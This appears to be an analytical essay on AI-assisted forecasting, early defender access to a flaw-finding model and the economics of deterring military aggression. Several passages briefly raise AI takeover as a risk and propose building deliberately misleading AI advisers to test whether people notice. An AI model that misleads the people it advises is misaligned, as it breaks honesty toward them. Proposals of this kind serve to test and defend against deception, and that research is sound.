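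Public forecasts can restrain an aggressor only if its generals, allies or voters believe them. A published track record helps, provided forecasters can't hide their failures. If a ministry tested ten models that guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, there would be a 27% chance that at least one got all five right. The ministry could then publish only that model's record. Registering every model and forecast in advance would prevent this.

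Finnveden also suggests that groups with different political loyalties train their own truth-seeking systems and see whether the results agree. He wants researchers to build deliberately misleading AI advisers to test whether people notice. An aggressor can't veto any of this, though it can keep its own military forecasts out of the comparison.

### Giving defenders a head start

Cybersecurity already has a version of early release to defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners, but not the public, access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By the end of July, some participants had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the participants fixed, and it expects checking flaws to become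 a bottleneck.

Developers could likewise give a strong planning system to likely targets of aggression first. But weak points in a border are harder to fix than flaws in software. If a state has 20 weak points and can fix two a month, a six-month head start would leave eight. That is still enough for an attacker who needs only one, although the state could watch eight more closely than 20.

Deciding who counts as a defender is also hard. A later version, Mythos 5.2, is available to vetted security teams in the American public sector, but governments that defend networks often attack them too. Governments can also interfere with who gets a model first. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to defenders. Harris and Cho explain that the company responded by turning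 off both models for every customer, and restored them only after the department lifted the order on 30 June.

### Which tools to build first

Finnveden prefers projects whose benefits will last. Such projects should improve as computing power grows instead of relying on hand-coded human knowledge, and should not duplicate work that companies already have strong reasons to do, such as improving AI agents. He also values projects that show governments and AI companies how useful good AI advice could be. He tentatively thinks it would be good for AI to become better at understanding the world relative to building new technology. He fears that new technology could cause accidents, mainly an AI takeover, or help the wrong people, mainly by giving them biological weapons, and thinks better understanding could reduce both risks. He also argues more generally for using AI to improve people's judgement,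 because very few powerful people want human extinction or an AI takeover, so most of the danger comes from mistakes.

The argument about mistakes fits reckless actors much better than aggressive ones. He counts geopolitical strategy as a form of understanding, so a tool for choosing when to invade might satisfy his criteria. It would also help to ask whether a tool stays useful to its owner when the other side can see the results. Software that checks whether two armies have withdrawn their artillery stays useful, but software that searches for undefended routes loses much of its value once the defender sees what it found.

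Forethought expects that as AI takes over more of the development work, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong tools quickly. If so, a developer's refusal to build a dangerous tool will delay a rich state less and less. The harder problems will be getting people to trust the right tools and checking whether the answers are true. Forethought also worries that people will keep relying on whichever tools they trust first, and it wants tools that outsiders can audit.

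Automated development could also widen the gap in accuracy between forecasts of an invasion's first weeks, which developers can score quickly, and forecasts of its aftermath. This is a good reason to work on forecasting the aftermath first, since short-range forecasting will improve anyway.

One way to do this is "past-casting", or testing a model on past events that it knows nothing about. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before 2003, ask it what would follow an invasion of Iraq, and score the answer immediately. Keeping later information out of the training data is difficult, and there would still be few wars to learn from. Good forecasts could also help an aggressor find a country whose inhabitants would accept its rule, but they would still discourage wars that begin well and end badly for the attacker.

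### Making attacks unprofitable

Resilience can make an attack not worth launching even if the attacker's forecasts are excellent. Suppose again that an attacker has a 60% chance of winning and would lose 1 if defeated. The target stores spare parts for its power grid, prepares to govern from several cities and trains reservists to keep fighting under occupation. If these measures cut the value of victory from 1 to 0.5, the expected value of an attack is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, so the attacker does better by not attacking.

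Those measures would not be enough to deter an attacker with a 90% chance of winning, because an attack would still be worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35. A secure ability to launch a second strike gives much stronger protection, but most states have no nuclear weapons, and it would be dangerous if many more acquired them.

The target also has to allow for an attacker that can compare many plans. If the attacker has three plans with 70%, 60% and 55% chances of success, and victory is still worth 1, blocking only the best leaves two that are worth trying. The target could use similar software to find all three. Even if it blocks them all, the attacker might turn to a weaker neighbour, so states that could be next have a reason to share the cost of protection.

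Resilience can also help an aggressor. Suppose a state stockpiles enough food, fuel and foreign currency to halve its losses from a failed war. If it would gain 1 from victory and lose 0.5 from defeat, down from 1, it gains on average by attacking whenever its chance of success is above one in three, instead of one in two. Missile silos and fuel depots could support defence or attack, but spare transformers and hospital generators in a country much weaker than its neighbours are unlikely to make it more aggressive.
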